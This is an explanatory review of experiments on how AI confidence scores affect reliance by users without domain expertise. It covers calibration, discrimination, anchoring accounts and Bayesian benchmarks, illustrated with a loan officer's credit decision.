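# How AI confidence scores anchor users without domain expertise, and whether counterfactual explanations help

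## Confidence scores and how reliance on them is measured

An AI decision aid proposes an answer to a case, and a person accepts or rejects it. Lenders use these aids on credit applications, and clinicians use them on medical images. Many aids also show a confidence score, a number that indicates how certain the system is of its answer. For example, a loan officer in the first week of the job might see an application marked "Reject, 91% confident". The screen gives no reasons and doesn't show how often past rejections at 91% were right. The officer has to decide whether to follow the recommendation without years of repaid and defaulted loans to compare the case with.

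The proposed answer is the *recommendation*, and the 91% is the *confidence score*. A score shown without an explanation, a track record or an alternative is a *standalone score*. Two claims about screens like this one need testing. The first is that a standalone score increases *over-reliance*, which means accepting a wrong recommendation. The second is that a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the application would have changed the system's output, makes the officer check more and accept fewer errors. A remedy can also go too far and lead the officer to reject correct recommendations, which is *under-reliance*.

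The EU AI Act treats human oversight as a safeguard for high-risk systems. Article 14, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. Creditworthiness assessment is an Annex III use, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes, so the earlier date applies to the loan officer's system. Article 14 does not specify how to measure over-reliance,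 so experiments are needed to determine whether a given display raises or lowers it.

### Where the number comes from

Confidence scores most commonly come from a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes. The classifier computes a raw value for each class, and a function called softmax turns these values into positive numbers that add up to one. With two classes whose raw values are *a* for "reject" and *b* for "approve", the score for "reject" is e^a / (e^a + e^b). If *a* is 2.31 higher than *b*, the score is 0.91, and the screen shows 91%. Some systems instead display the margin between the top two classes, which here is 0.91 minus 0.09, or 82 percentage points. The officer may therefore see 91 or 82 for the same output, depending on which the designer chose to display.

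A developer can get a confidence score from a language model in several ways. One is to use the likelihood the model assigned to the words of its answer. Another is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. The developer can also ask the model how sure it is, but the reply is more generated text, with no guaranteed link to the other two measures. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) describes confidence estimation for language models as an open research area.

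The softmax formula does not ensure that a score of 0.91 means a 91% chance of being right. Training pushes a network to score the correct class far above the others on examples it has seen, but on new cases it can score a wrong class far above the others too. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, trained a network to tell melanoma from harmless moles and used 15 of its test photographs in a study of people with no training in the field. The network's average raw score on the 15 was 0.88, and it was right on 12 of them, or 80%. It classified one melanoma as benign with a score of 0.94. Before seeing that answer, 86% of the participants had called the picture cancer, although they leaned towards "cancer" in general. Fifteen pictures are too few to prove much about a network, but on the full set of 50 test pictures, the score for cancer differed from the observed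 frequency by 11 percentage points on average. A statistical correction reduced the gap to 6 points.

### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of recommendations that are correct at that confidence. If a system is well calibrated, about 91 of every 100 recommendations it makes with 91% confidence are correct. *Discrimination* is how well the score separates correct recommendations from incorrect ones, regardless of its absolute level. Researchers usually measure it with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct recommendation has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. Researchers use these measures for people as well as machines. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language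 Models* (2025) calls them metacognitive calibration and metacognitive sensitivity.

A score can have either property without the other. In this invented example each system handles 100 cases and gets 80 of them right.

| System | Score on screen | Cases | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: calibrated, no discrimination | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| B: discriminates, badly calibrated | 99% | 80 | 80 | 0 |
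| | 90% | 20 | 0 | 20 |

System A's score is calibrated, but it doesn't help an officer choose which recommendations to reject because it is the same every time. System B's score has an AUC of 1, so an officer who knew the system's record would reject every recommendation scored 90% and never be wrong. An officer seeing "90%" for the first time will probably think it is high and accept the recommendation. Even when a standalone score carries useful information, the person may have no way to interpret it.

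Poor calibration is easier for a developer to repair than poor discrimination. Recalibration, which maps each old score to a new one after training, could turn B's 90% into 0%. It cannot fix A, whose cases all have the same score and would all get the same new one. Li and Steyvers note that fixing poor discrimination typically requires changing the model or its training.

Their experiment suggests how much discrimination affects users' accuracy. They had 110 people watch three-second animations of coloured dots and name the most frequent colour, first alone and then with an AI's answer and confidence score. Four groups had an AI that was right 66% of the time, and only the AUC of its scores differed. Participants' final accuracy was 67% with an AUC of 0.50, 69% with 0.76, 73% with 0.89 and 78% with 0.99. A fifth group also reached 78% with an AUC of 0.99, although its AI was right only 55%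 of the time, about as often as participants working alone. Participants learned the correct answer after each of their 100 trials, so they could find out how far to trust the scores. This limits how far the findings apply to the loan officer, since a loan can take years to go bad.

Not everyone uses these words in the same way. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a 2026 experiment with logic puzzles by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, counts a single recommendation as calibrated when it is right and labelled "high" or wrong and labelled "low". Applied to a set of recommendations, this definition describes discrimination in the sense above.

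### Four outcomes

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it. Suppose the loan officer works through 100 applications with a system that is right on 80. (These counts are invented too, and they assume that someone can later establish the correct decision.)

| | Officer accepts | Officer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Recommendation wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
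| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the officer accepts, which here is 14 of 20, or 70%. The under-reliance rate is the share of correct recommendations that the officer rejects, which is 8 of 80, or 10%. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation yields the correct decision. The officer therefore decides correctly in 78 cases, 72 by accepting a correct recommendation and 6 by rejecting a wrong one, compared with 80 for the system alone.

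Total agreement with the AI, 86% here, does not distinguish good reliance from bad. Another officer might also accept 86 recommendations, but with a different split of 79 right and 7 wrong. That officer's over-reliance would be 35%, under-reliance about 1%, and team accuracy 92%.

Team accuracy can also hide a change in reliance. If the first officer accepts five more right recommendations and five more wrong ones, accuracy stays at 78% while over-reliance rises from 70% to 95%. Something like this happened in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), where one form of explanation came with higher over-reliance, but accuracy was similar in all three conditions (65.9%, 65.5% and 66.9%). According to the preliminary analysis, this was because of effects that offset each other.

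An over-reliance rate can also mislead on its own, because a person who rejects all of the AI's advice gets the best possible score, zero. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used objective measures of reliance. Thirteen reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance, so at least five reported over-reliance without under-reliance.

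High over-reliance among people without domain expertise does not prove that a confidence score misled them. In Li and Steyvers's decision model, a person should accept a recommendation whenever its chance of being right, given its score, is at least as high as the person's own. Someone who is only guessing should therefore always accept. On the invented counts, always accepting gives 100% over-reliance and 80% accuracy, which is more accurate than the officer's selective acceptance. To show that a score misled people, a study must compare the same recommendations with and without the score and find that people accept more wrong ones when they see it.

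### One-step and two-step workflows

In a one-step workflow, the person sees the case and the recommendation together and answers once. In a two-step workflow, the person answers before seeing the recommendation and may then revise the answer.

Researchers can fill in the four-outcome table from a one-step study, but they cannot determine whether an officer who accepted a wrong recommendation would have made the same mistake unaided. To estimate that, they need a second group that works without the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes the calculation. Suppose 40% of the unaided group disagree with a certain wrong recommendation, but only 10% of the group that sees it do. Disagreement is 30 percentage points lower out of a possible 40, which gives an acceptance rate of 75%. This is a group estimate and doesn't show whether any particular person changed their mind. If everyone in the unaided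 group already agrees with the AI, disagreement cannot fall, and the rate is recorded as zero.

A two-step study observes the change directly. Here are the same 100 applications again, now with the officer's first answers.

| Recommendation | First answer | Cases | Accepted in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agreed with it | 50 | 50 |
| Right | Disagreed | 30 | 22 |
| Wrong | Agreed with it | 8 | 8 |
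| Wrong | Disagreed | 12 | 6 |

Alone, the officer was right in 62 cases (the 50 in the first row and the 12 in the last). After seeing the system's answers, the officer corrected 22 mistakes and abandoned 6 correct answers, which left 78 correct. The table assumes that the officer never abandons an answer the system supports. This is close to what people do, since Cao and colleagues saw people abandon such answers in 6 of 375 cases.

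Over-reliance is 14 of 20, or 70%, if it includes the eight wrong recommendations that matched the officer's own first answer, and 6 of 12, or 50%, if it includes only changes of mind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only changes of mind, because reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer and the advice coincide. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that compare only the final answer with the recommendation and ten that look at cases of initial disagreement. Fregosi and colleagues also start from disagreements but report odds, the number of good answers abandoned divided by the number kept. With six of each, the odds are 1, whereas the percentage abandoned is 50%. Figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare without checking what the denominator includes.

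Counting only disagreements also leaves few cases to analyze. The 50 participants in the skin cancer study made 750 decisions. The network was wrong in 150 of them, and the participant's first answer differed from the network's in just 86 of those. The study divided participants among four displays, so each display had between 18 and 24 cases in which a participant could switch to a wrong answer. A study of that size could easily miss a moderate difference between displays.

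Asking for a first answer may itself change behaviour, because people look at the case before the recommendation can anchor them, that is, pull their judgment further than its information warrants. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which delaying the AI's suggestion reduced over-reliance. Two-step experiments may therefore understate how often people accept errors when the recommendation is there from the start, as it is on the loan officer's screen. Raees and Papangelis found the two-step design in 20 of their 22 studies and a one-step design in four, as some papers used both. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited lay users or crowd workers, so most of the evidence from these measures concerns people outside the field of the decision, with very few experts for comparison.

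## How a displayed number pulls a judgment

Anchoring got its name from experiments unrelated to AI. In the best-known one, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get an arbitrary number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose wheel gave 10, and 45 in the group whose wheel gave 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

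Participants had watched the wheel spin, so they had no reason to treat its number as evidence about the United Nations. A confidence score, by contrast, usually carries some information, so a person who moves towards it may be reasoning well. Much of the difficulty in this subject lies in distinguishing that reasoning from anchoring.

Anchoring is generally a large effect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, puts the average gap between the judgments of people who saw a high number and those who saw a low one at about 0.8 standard deviations. But a preprint of the same analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, reports weaker or absent effects when the number was random, when it measured something other than the quantity being judged, and when people knew the subject or had an incentive to be accurate. Some of what researchers count as anchoring may therefore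 be people treating a plausible number as a hint, which is often sensible.

### Adjusting too little, or recalling the wrong things

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the anchor, move away from it, and stop too early. In another of their demonstrations, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then extrapolated much too little.

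Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, objected that adjustment cannot explain why plausible anchors also affect estimates. In earlier research, asking prices between $65,900 and $83,900 had pulled estimates of the value of a house listed at $74,900. A person who finds the anchor believable has no obvious reason to adjust away from it. Strack and Mussweiler proposed *selective accessibility* instead. To decide whether the Brandenburg Gate is taller than 150 metres, people imagine a gate that tall and recall facts that fit. Those facts are still in mind when they estimate its height.

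They tested this on 32 students, telling them that the numbers were random. Some students compared a monument's height with an anchor and then estimated its height, while others made the same comparison and then estimated its width. When both questions concerned the same dimension, the high anchor raised estimates by 1.75 standard deviations relative to the low one. When the dimension changed, the difference was only 0.24. If the number alone caused the effect, it should have shifted both estimates about equally. However, each condition had only about eight students.

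The two accounts suggest different remedies for the loan officer who sees "Reject, 91% confident". If the officer starts from "reject" and stops reconsidering too soon, more time or effort should help. If the officer searches the application for signs of a bad borrower, more time may only turn up more of those signs, and a reason to approve should help more. A counterfactual explanation might supply one. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Do as AI say* that this kind of one-sided search partly explained why doctors followed wrong advice on chest X-rays, but they did not test that explanation.

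Neither account is secure. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if people adjust step by step, they should stay closer to the anchor when they have less time. They ran four experiments with 898 people, with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance, and found no such effect. They also believe other researchers have already falsified selective accessibility. Yet *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring*, a conference paper, still treats selective accessibility as the dominant model. Weber and Röseler (2025) describe anchoring as very robust but its psychological mechanism as not yet fully clarified, which seems right.

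### Three effects with one name

Researchers use "anchoring" for at least three things that can happen when a person sees an AI's output.

- **The pull of the answer.** The officer sees "reject" and becomes more likely to reject. This can happen with no number on the screen.
- **The weight of the score.** The officer follows "reject, 91%" more readily than "reject, 60%".
- **Confidence drift.** After many screens with scores around 90%, the officer becomes surer of decisions in general, including ones made without the system.

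Only confidence drift closely resembles the wheel of fortune experiment, because the officer's certainty and the score are both percentages. The choice to reject or approve is not a number, so a score of 91 is no closer to "reject" than to "approve". The score can still affect that choice by changing how much the officer trusts the recommendation.

Most anchoring studies ask people for a free estimate. In one of their four experiments, Röseler and colleagues instead gave participants a numerical hint and then asked them which of two figures was the number of *b*s in a block of letters they had glimpsed. The hint did not detectably draw participants towards the figure nearer to it. The experiment had 60 participants rather than the planned 100, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that findings about numerical estimates also apply to accepting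 or rejecting a recommendation.

### How far a person should move

To call any of these effects a bias, one needs to know how far a well-reasoning person would move. Bayes' theorem gives the answer for simple cases. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose that A and B are the only possible answers, that they are equally common, and that the system errs equally often on each. If recommendations like the one on the screen are right with probability *p*, then a recommendation of B changes a person's odds as follows:

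new odds on B = old odds on B × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Suppose someone is 60% sure of A and then sees the recommendation "B, 90%". Their initial odds on B are 40/60, or 0.67. If the score is calibrated, the recommendation multiplies those odds by 90/10, which gives 6. Odds of 6 to 1 are a probability of about 86%, so this person should give up A and become fairly sure of B. If such recommendations are right only 65% of the time, the multiplier drops to 65/35, or 1.86. The new odds are then 1.24, a probability of about 55%, so the person should lean only slightly towards B.

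| Own view beforehand | Probability of B if such recommendations are right 90% of the time | If they are right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No view | 90% | 65% |
| 60% sure of A | 86% | 55% |
| 70% sure of A | 79% | 44% |
| 80% sure of A | 69% | 32% |

A person with no view should be exactly as confident in the system's answer as the system is accurate, so accepting that answer is correct in both columns. Whether the 90% score is deserved changes the right decision only for people whose confidence in A is between 65% and 90%. They should switch if the score is deserved and stay with A if it is not. A lay user's deference is therefore an error only to the extent that the score is undeserved or the user ignored evidence they had.

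Lay users who follow a confidence score may be less at fault than the word "anchoring" suggests, but an inflated score can still harm someone with no view of their own. A loan officer who believes a recommendation is 90% likely to be right may see no point in asking a colleague, while a 65% chance would justify asking. An inflated score can discourage checking even when accepting the recommendation would be the best choice if the user couldn't check it.

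The calculation also assumes that the person's evidence is independent of the system's, meaning that once the right answer is fixed, knowing one would not help to predict the other. This is often false, since the officer and the system use the same form. If the system's 90% is calibrated and already reflects everything the officer knows, the officer should go all the way to 90%. If the officer has already taken into account everything the system used, the recommendation adds nothing and the officer should stay at 40% for B.

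*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) built anchoring into this formula. In its model, a person multiplies three ratios, for prior beliefs, the facts of the case and the AI's output, and each ratio is raised to a power that represents bias. The power on the AI's ratio is β. When every power is 1, the person follows Bayes' theorem. Anchoring means that β is above 1. In the example, someone who knows the recommendations are right 65% of the time but applies a β of 2 would multiply the odds by 1.86 twice and end 70% sure of B, when 55% was warranted.

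The model also shows that experimenters who record only decisions cannot distinguish anchoring from a false belief about the system. A person who takes an undeserved 90% at face value and reasons perfectly from it ends at 86%. So does a person who knows that the true accuracy is 65% but gives the output a β of about 3.5. Only the second person is anchored, in the sense of giving the output more weight than they themselves think it deserves.

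### The pull of the recommended answer

Rastogi and colleagues asked crowd workers to predict whether a student would pass or fail a course, using facts such as past failures, absences and the parents' education. Participants first practised on 15 cases with the correct answers. They also learned that the AI was 85% accurate, which was true of the practice cases but not of the test.

The larger of their two experiments had 479 participants and 40 test cases, on which the AI was right about 60% of the time. On the cases where the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, a group working without the AI was right 61.8% of the time. Another group had the same 25 seconds for each of those cases but also saw the AI's wrong recommendation, and it was right only 37.5% of the time. That group saw no confidence scores, so the recommended answer alone must have caused the drop of 24 percentage points.

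This is good evidence that a wrong answer on the screen pulls people towards it. It is weaker evidence of anchoring because, by the Bayesian benchmark, anyone who believed the stated 85% accuracy and was less than 85% sure of their own answer should have followed the AI. The researchers overstated the accuracy on purpose to induce anchoring, but they may have induced a false belief instead. A group that knew the true accuracy would have helped to distinguish anchoring from the effect of that belief.

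Their smaller experiment tested whether more time reduces anchoring. The 47 participants judged 36 students, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each and the AI's answer visible from the start. In eight cases where the AI had been right, the researchers reversed its answer, so that someone who had learned the task could catch the mistake. Participants rejected these reversed answers 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, however long they had.

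Rastogi and colleagues read this as support for the adjustment account. But nobody in this experiment worked without the AI, so it doesn't show how well people can judge a student in 10 seconds on their own. Someone who runs out of time before reaching an opinion has good reason to accept an answer they believe is 85% likely to be right. Results from Röseler and colleagues favour this reading. When they had people estimate the lengths of rivers, a time limit roughly halved the typical time spent, but the anchors affected hurried and unhurried people about equally. High anchors raised the estimates by 1,629 km under time pressure and by 1,507 km without it, a difference well within chance. Extra time may help people use what they know about the case without changing the anchor's effect.

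Extra time did not help by itself in the larger experiment either. One group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high, but was not told why. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, this group did no better than a group with about 18 seconds for every case (37.5% against 36.4%). Another group had the same schedule but also saw the AI's confidence labeled "low" or "high", and its accuracy on those cases was 43.8%. The labels seem to have helped, though accuracy was still far below the 61.8% that people achieved without the AI. No group saw the labels without the changes in time, so the experiment cannot isolate the labels' effect. Across all 40 cases, the four groups that used the AI were between 61% and 62% accurate.

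### Confidence that drifts towards the AI's

In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how an AI's confidence scores affect people's certainty about their own answers. Their 270 participants, recruited online in the United States, predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age, occupation and education. Each participant made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI, and another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence scores averaged 80.4%, so it was well calibrated overall. Participants were right about 64% of the time without its help.

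In the stage with the AI, participants gave their own answer and their confidence in it before seeing the AI's, so any change in that first confidence came from scores they had seen on earlier cases. Li and colleagues measured the distance between each person's average confidence and 80.4%. The distance shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations when the AI was introduced. It grew slightly after the AI was removed, but remained about 0.3 standard deviations smaller than at the start. Some people who had begun above 80.4% became less confident, and many who had begun below it became more confident.

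The participants' accuracy did not change, so most of them became more overconfident as their confidence moved towards the AI's. In the stage with the AI, 201 of the 270 were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI. In the first stage, more accurate participants had also been slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). In the two later stages, this correlation was too weak to detect.

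Feedback weakened the drift. Half the participants learned after each case whether they had been right, and their distance in the final stage was no longer clearly different from their distance at the start. Most of the drift persisted in the other half, whose situation is closer to the loan officer's. Participants showed no detectable difference whether the AI advised them, shared the decision with them or decided alone while they watched.

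The design has two gaps. First, every participant used an AI in the middle stage, so no group shows how confidence changes with practice alone. Most people began below 80.4%, so anything that raised their confidence would have moved them towards the AI. A steady rise with practice would not easily explain why the distance grew again after the AI was removed, but practice may have caused part of the change. Second, everyone saw an AI with the same average confidence. If the scores were responsible, a group whose AI averaged 60% should have drifted downwards, but the experiment had no such group. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) cites the experiment as part of the case that "confidence transfer" is a robust mechanism, but the design cannot support that claim without this comparison.

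Confidence drift may lead to under-reliance on the AI rather than over-reliance, though the evidence is correlational. Among participants advised by the AI, those whose confidence least matched their accuracy switched less often from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. They also kept more of their own mistakes when the AI was right, and their final accuracy was lower. Li and colleagues think that people who had become overconfident stuck with their own answers.

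After seeing the advice, participants' average confidence in their final answers was only 3 points from the AI's, compared with 8 points for their first answers. This shift was reasonable, because someone who adopts an answer from a system that is right 80% of the time should be about 80% sure of it. If the system were overconfident, the same habit would leave people equally overconfident.

### The missing test

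A test of anchoring itself would follow the design of the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Participants would know how accurate the system is, and would watch it draw a score at random, say 55% or 95%, and attach it to a recommendation. If people accepted more recommendations marked 95% than recommendations marked 55%, the score would have influenced them even though it gave them no information about the recommendation. Another group would see the same recommendations without a score, to show whether 95% raises acceptance or 55% lowers it.

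Nobody seems to have run this experiment on AI scores. Rastogi and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Springer and colleagues in which people trusted an algorithm whose predictions were random, but those people had a reason to trust it because they had heard that it was accurate. In the coloured-dots experiment by Li and Steyvers, one group saw uninformative scores, with an AUC of 0.50. But no group saw the recommendations without scores, so we can't tell whether the uninformative scores influenced anyone. Experiments that vary the score while holding the recommendation fixed are closer to the missing test, but their participants generally have reason to think that the score is informative.

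A designer needs the answer to decide what to fix. If the loan officer accepts too many wrong rejections because the 91% is too high, recalibrating the system to show an accurate 65% should solve much of the problem. If the officer is anchored, even an accurate number will sway the decision too much, and the designer would have to change when the officer sees it or what else is on the screen.

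## What a score shown by itself does

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy compared people who saw a model's confidence scores with people who did not (*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, 2020). People relied more on the model when its score was high, but their decisions did not become more accurate. Many later studies build on this result.

### Reliance follows the score

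Their 72 participants, recruited on the online task marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Each case listed eight facts, such as age and occupation, and showed how common high incomes were among people who shared each one. After 20 practice cases with the correct answers, participants worked through 40 more. In each, they made a prediction and then chose between it and the model's. They earned 5 cents for a correct final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

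Half the participants saw the model's confidence, stated as the number of times out of 10 it was correct on similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures matched the model's real accuracy. They also drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, so that participants would see plenty of uncertain predictions.

Without scores, participants switched to the model's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. With scores, they switched clearly more often when confidence was above 80%, and perhaps a little less often when it was below 60%. The scores had the same effect on participants who had to decide whether to hand a case to the model before seeing its prediction. These participants could not know whether the model agreed with them, so they must have been responding to the score itself.

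Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time. Participants' final accuracy was about the same with and without confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for participants and the model. When the model's confidence was high, participants seldom disagreed with it, so they had few answers to change. When its confidence was low, their own answers were no more accurate than the model's.

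Even without this overlap, the gain would have been small. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 cases, a person is right on 80, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 26 cases, and the model is right on 18 of those. If a high score makes the person switch to the model's answer in 60% of disagreements instead of 40%, the person corrects 3.6 more mistakes and gives up 1.6 more right answers, a net gain of 2 in 100. Only two of the five bands were above 80%, so accuracy across the whole experiment would rise by less than 1 percentage point. With 1,440 decisions on each side, chance could easily produce a larger difference.

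In this example, accuracy improves even though the person also accepts more wrong recommendations. Zhang and colleagues did not report switches to right and wrong answers separately, so their experiment doesn't show how far over-reliance rose.

Their participants also had more information than a standalone score. They had practised with the correct answers, knew the model's accuracy on the last ten practice cases, and learned the outcome of every later case.

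People's reliance on an AI is not always linked to its confidence score. In the question-answering experiment *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence was not a strong predictor of whether people switched, and the quality of its explanations substantially changed the effect of confidence.

### Confident errors and hesitant right answers

Zhang and colleagues used reliable confidence scores. Fregosi and colleagues studied what happens when many of the scores are unreliable. They had 184 adults attempt 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labeled as high, medium or low confidence. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on ten puzzles. In an earlier pilot, people working alone were right about 26% of the time.

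On eight puzzles the label matched the answer, with "high" on a right answer or "low" on a wrong one. On seven it was mismatched, with "low" on a right answer or "high" on a wrong one. On the remaining five the label was "medium". Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the matched puzzles and by 2 on the mismatched ones.

The study's measure of appropriate reliance is the share of cases in which people used the advice well. A case counted if the person gave the right final answer despite wrong advice, or used right advice to correct a mistake. When the person and the AI agreed, the case counted if the person's confidence changed suitably. The share was 0.47 on matched puzzles and 0.25 on mismatched ones. It was 0.49 for the high label, 0.43 for medium and 0.27 for low.

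Automation bias, the odds of abandoning a correct first answer after wrong advice, was 0.14 on matched puzzles and 0.46 on mismatched ones. Conservatism bias, the odds of keeping a wrong first answer after correct advice, was 0.54 on matched puzzles and 6.29 on mismatched ones.

These look like findings about calibration, but they are really findings about the label. A wrong recommendation with a matching label is simply a wrong recommendation labelled "low". The automation bias for matched puzzles is therefore the same figure as for low labels, and the one for mismatched puzzles is the same as for high labels. The odds are easier to read as percentages:

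| Label | Automation bias (odds) | Right answers abandoned after wrong advice | Conservatism bias (odds) | Wrong answers corrected after right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 32% | 0.53 | 65% |
| Medium | 0.07 | 7% | 1.44 | 41% |
| Low | 0.14 | 12% | 5.96 | 14% |

People followed advice labeled "high" confidence much more often than advice labeled "low", whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, people corrected their wrong first answers 51 percentage points less often with the "low" label than with the "high" one. When the AI was wrong, they abandoned their right first answers 20 points less often with the "low" label. Most first answers were probably wrong, as in the pilot, so there were many more mistakes to correct than right answers to protect. In this experiment, "low" labels on right advice may therefore have done more harm than "high" labels on wrong advice.

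The label matched the answer on eight of the 15 puzzles labelled "high" or "low", which is close to chance. Participants had no reason to suspect this, and the researchers had kept wrong and mismatched advice out of the first three puzzles so that people would not distrust the system too soon.

No participants saw the recommendations without a label, so the experiment cannot show whether "high" raised acceptance or "low" reduced it. The labels were words, which may affect people differently from a number such as "91%". The researchers also did not vary or control for expertise.

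Everyone also saw the same labels on the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the differences may come from the puzzles. One hint of this is that people abandoned fewer right answers with the medium label than with the low one, though a more confident label should have drawn more people away. Finally, the measure of automation bias doesn't count people who were wrong at first and then switched to the AI's different wrong answer. If participants resembled those in the pilot, about three-quarters of the wrong recommendations went to people who were already wrong.

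In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) avoided two of these problems by using percentages and randomly assigning people to groups. Their 126 participants chose which of three cities a photograph showed, then saw the AI's answer and confidence score. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

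| Average score | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy over own first answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

People lost roughly 40% of the benefit of the AI's advice when its scores were 10 points too high or too low. The study's rate of "misuse", or adopting wrong advice, was 41% with inflated scores and 28% with accurate ones. Its rate of "disuse", or rejecting right advice, was 83% with deflated scores and 73% with accurate ones. These rates must have a different denominator from the adoption figures, because if the group with accurate scores had rejected 73% of right advice and 72% of wrong advice, it could not have adopted 57% overall. The direction of the changes is therefore more useful than their size. This study had no group without a score either.

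### The same recommendation with and without a score

The best evidence that scores help comes from *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023). Each of its 445 online participants judged cases from one of three datasets, on income, credit or student performance. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. The researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance. Participants who saw the uncertainty decided more accurately than those who saw only the prediction.

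That comparison isolates the effect of the uncertainty display, but the display was unusual. Marusich and colleagues made 100 slightly altered copies of each case and ran the classifier on all of them to see how much its probabilities varied. They then checked the estimates against the true answers, which a lender cannot do for a loan it has not made yet.

They checked with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, and found that it separated the classifier's right predictions from its wrong ones very well. But with two classes, a right prediction gives the true class a probability above 50%, so its squared error is always below 0.25, while a wrong prediction's is always above 0.25. Almost any classifier would pass, so the check doesn't show how well the displayed uncertainty distinguished right predictions from wrong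 ones. Participants also learned the outcome of each case, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

*Why not both?* (2025), an experiment on predicting salaries, gives less clear evidence than its abstract suggests. The abstract reports 120 participants, but the methods section reports 112. One group saw only the model's prediction, another also saw its confidence, and two more saw additional information. The abstract concludes that uncertainty estimates were enough to improve accuracy. People who saw the score did improve on their own first answers, and they also did better than the model, which was right on 75% of the cases.

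But the group without a score also improved on its first answers, and its average gain was the largest of the four groups. It did not do clearly better than the model, but it had started from a lower level. The experiment therefore shows that people with a score improved, but not that the score was the reason. They also switched to the model's answer less often than the group without a score, in 37% of disagreements compared with 50%. If any number on the screen increased reliance, we would expect them to switch more often.

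Participants in this study also rated how much they had relied on the model for each case. These ratings clearly followed the model's confidence only in the group that saw a score alone. In that group, they were 19% higher for confident predictions according to the article, but 10% higher according to a table in the preprint, *Why not both?* (2023). In the other three groups, the differences in the preprint were all below 2%.

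One of those groups saw the score together with the model's recall for each class, which is the share of actual high or low earners that the model identifies. When people in this group were unsure and the model was confident, they switched in 89% of cases if the model predicted a low salary and in 41% if it predicted a high one. Among people who saw only the score, the figures were 60% and 57%.

People can evidently give a model's track record more weight than its score, but this track record may have misled them. *Why not both?* treats a recall of 91% as if the model were right 91% of the time when it predicts that class, but that would be its precision. A model can miss many high earners and still be right nearly every time it identifies one, so low recall is not a good reason to reject a prediction that someone is a high earner.

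*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six designs for an AI that helps people choose meals suitable for someone with diabetes. Each of the 108 participants answered 20 questions, first alone, then with a recommendation, and then with one of six additions. Eighteen of them were shown the AI's confidence as the addition, and their accuracy improved significantly. They had first seen every recommendation without a score, so the study does compare recommendations with and without one. But the score always came on their third look at the same meals, and a third look may improve accuracy by itself.

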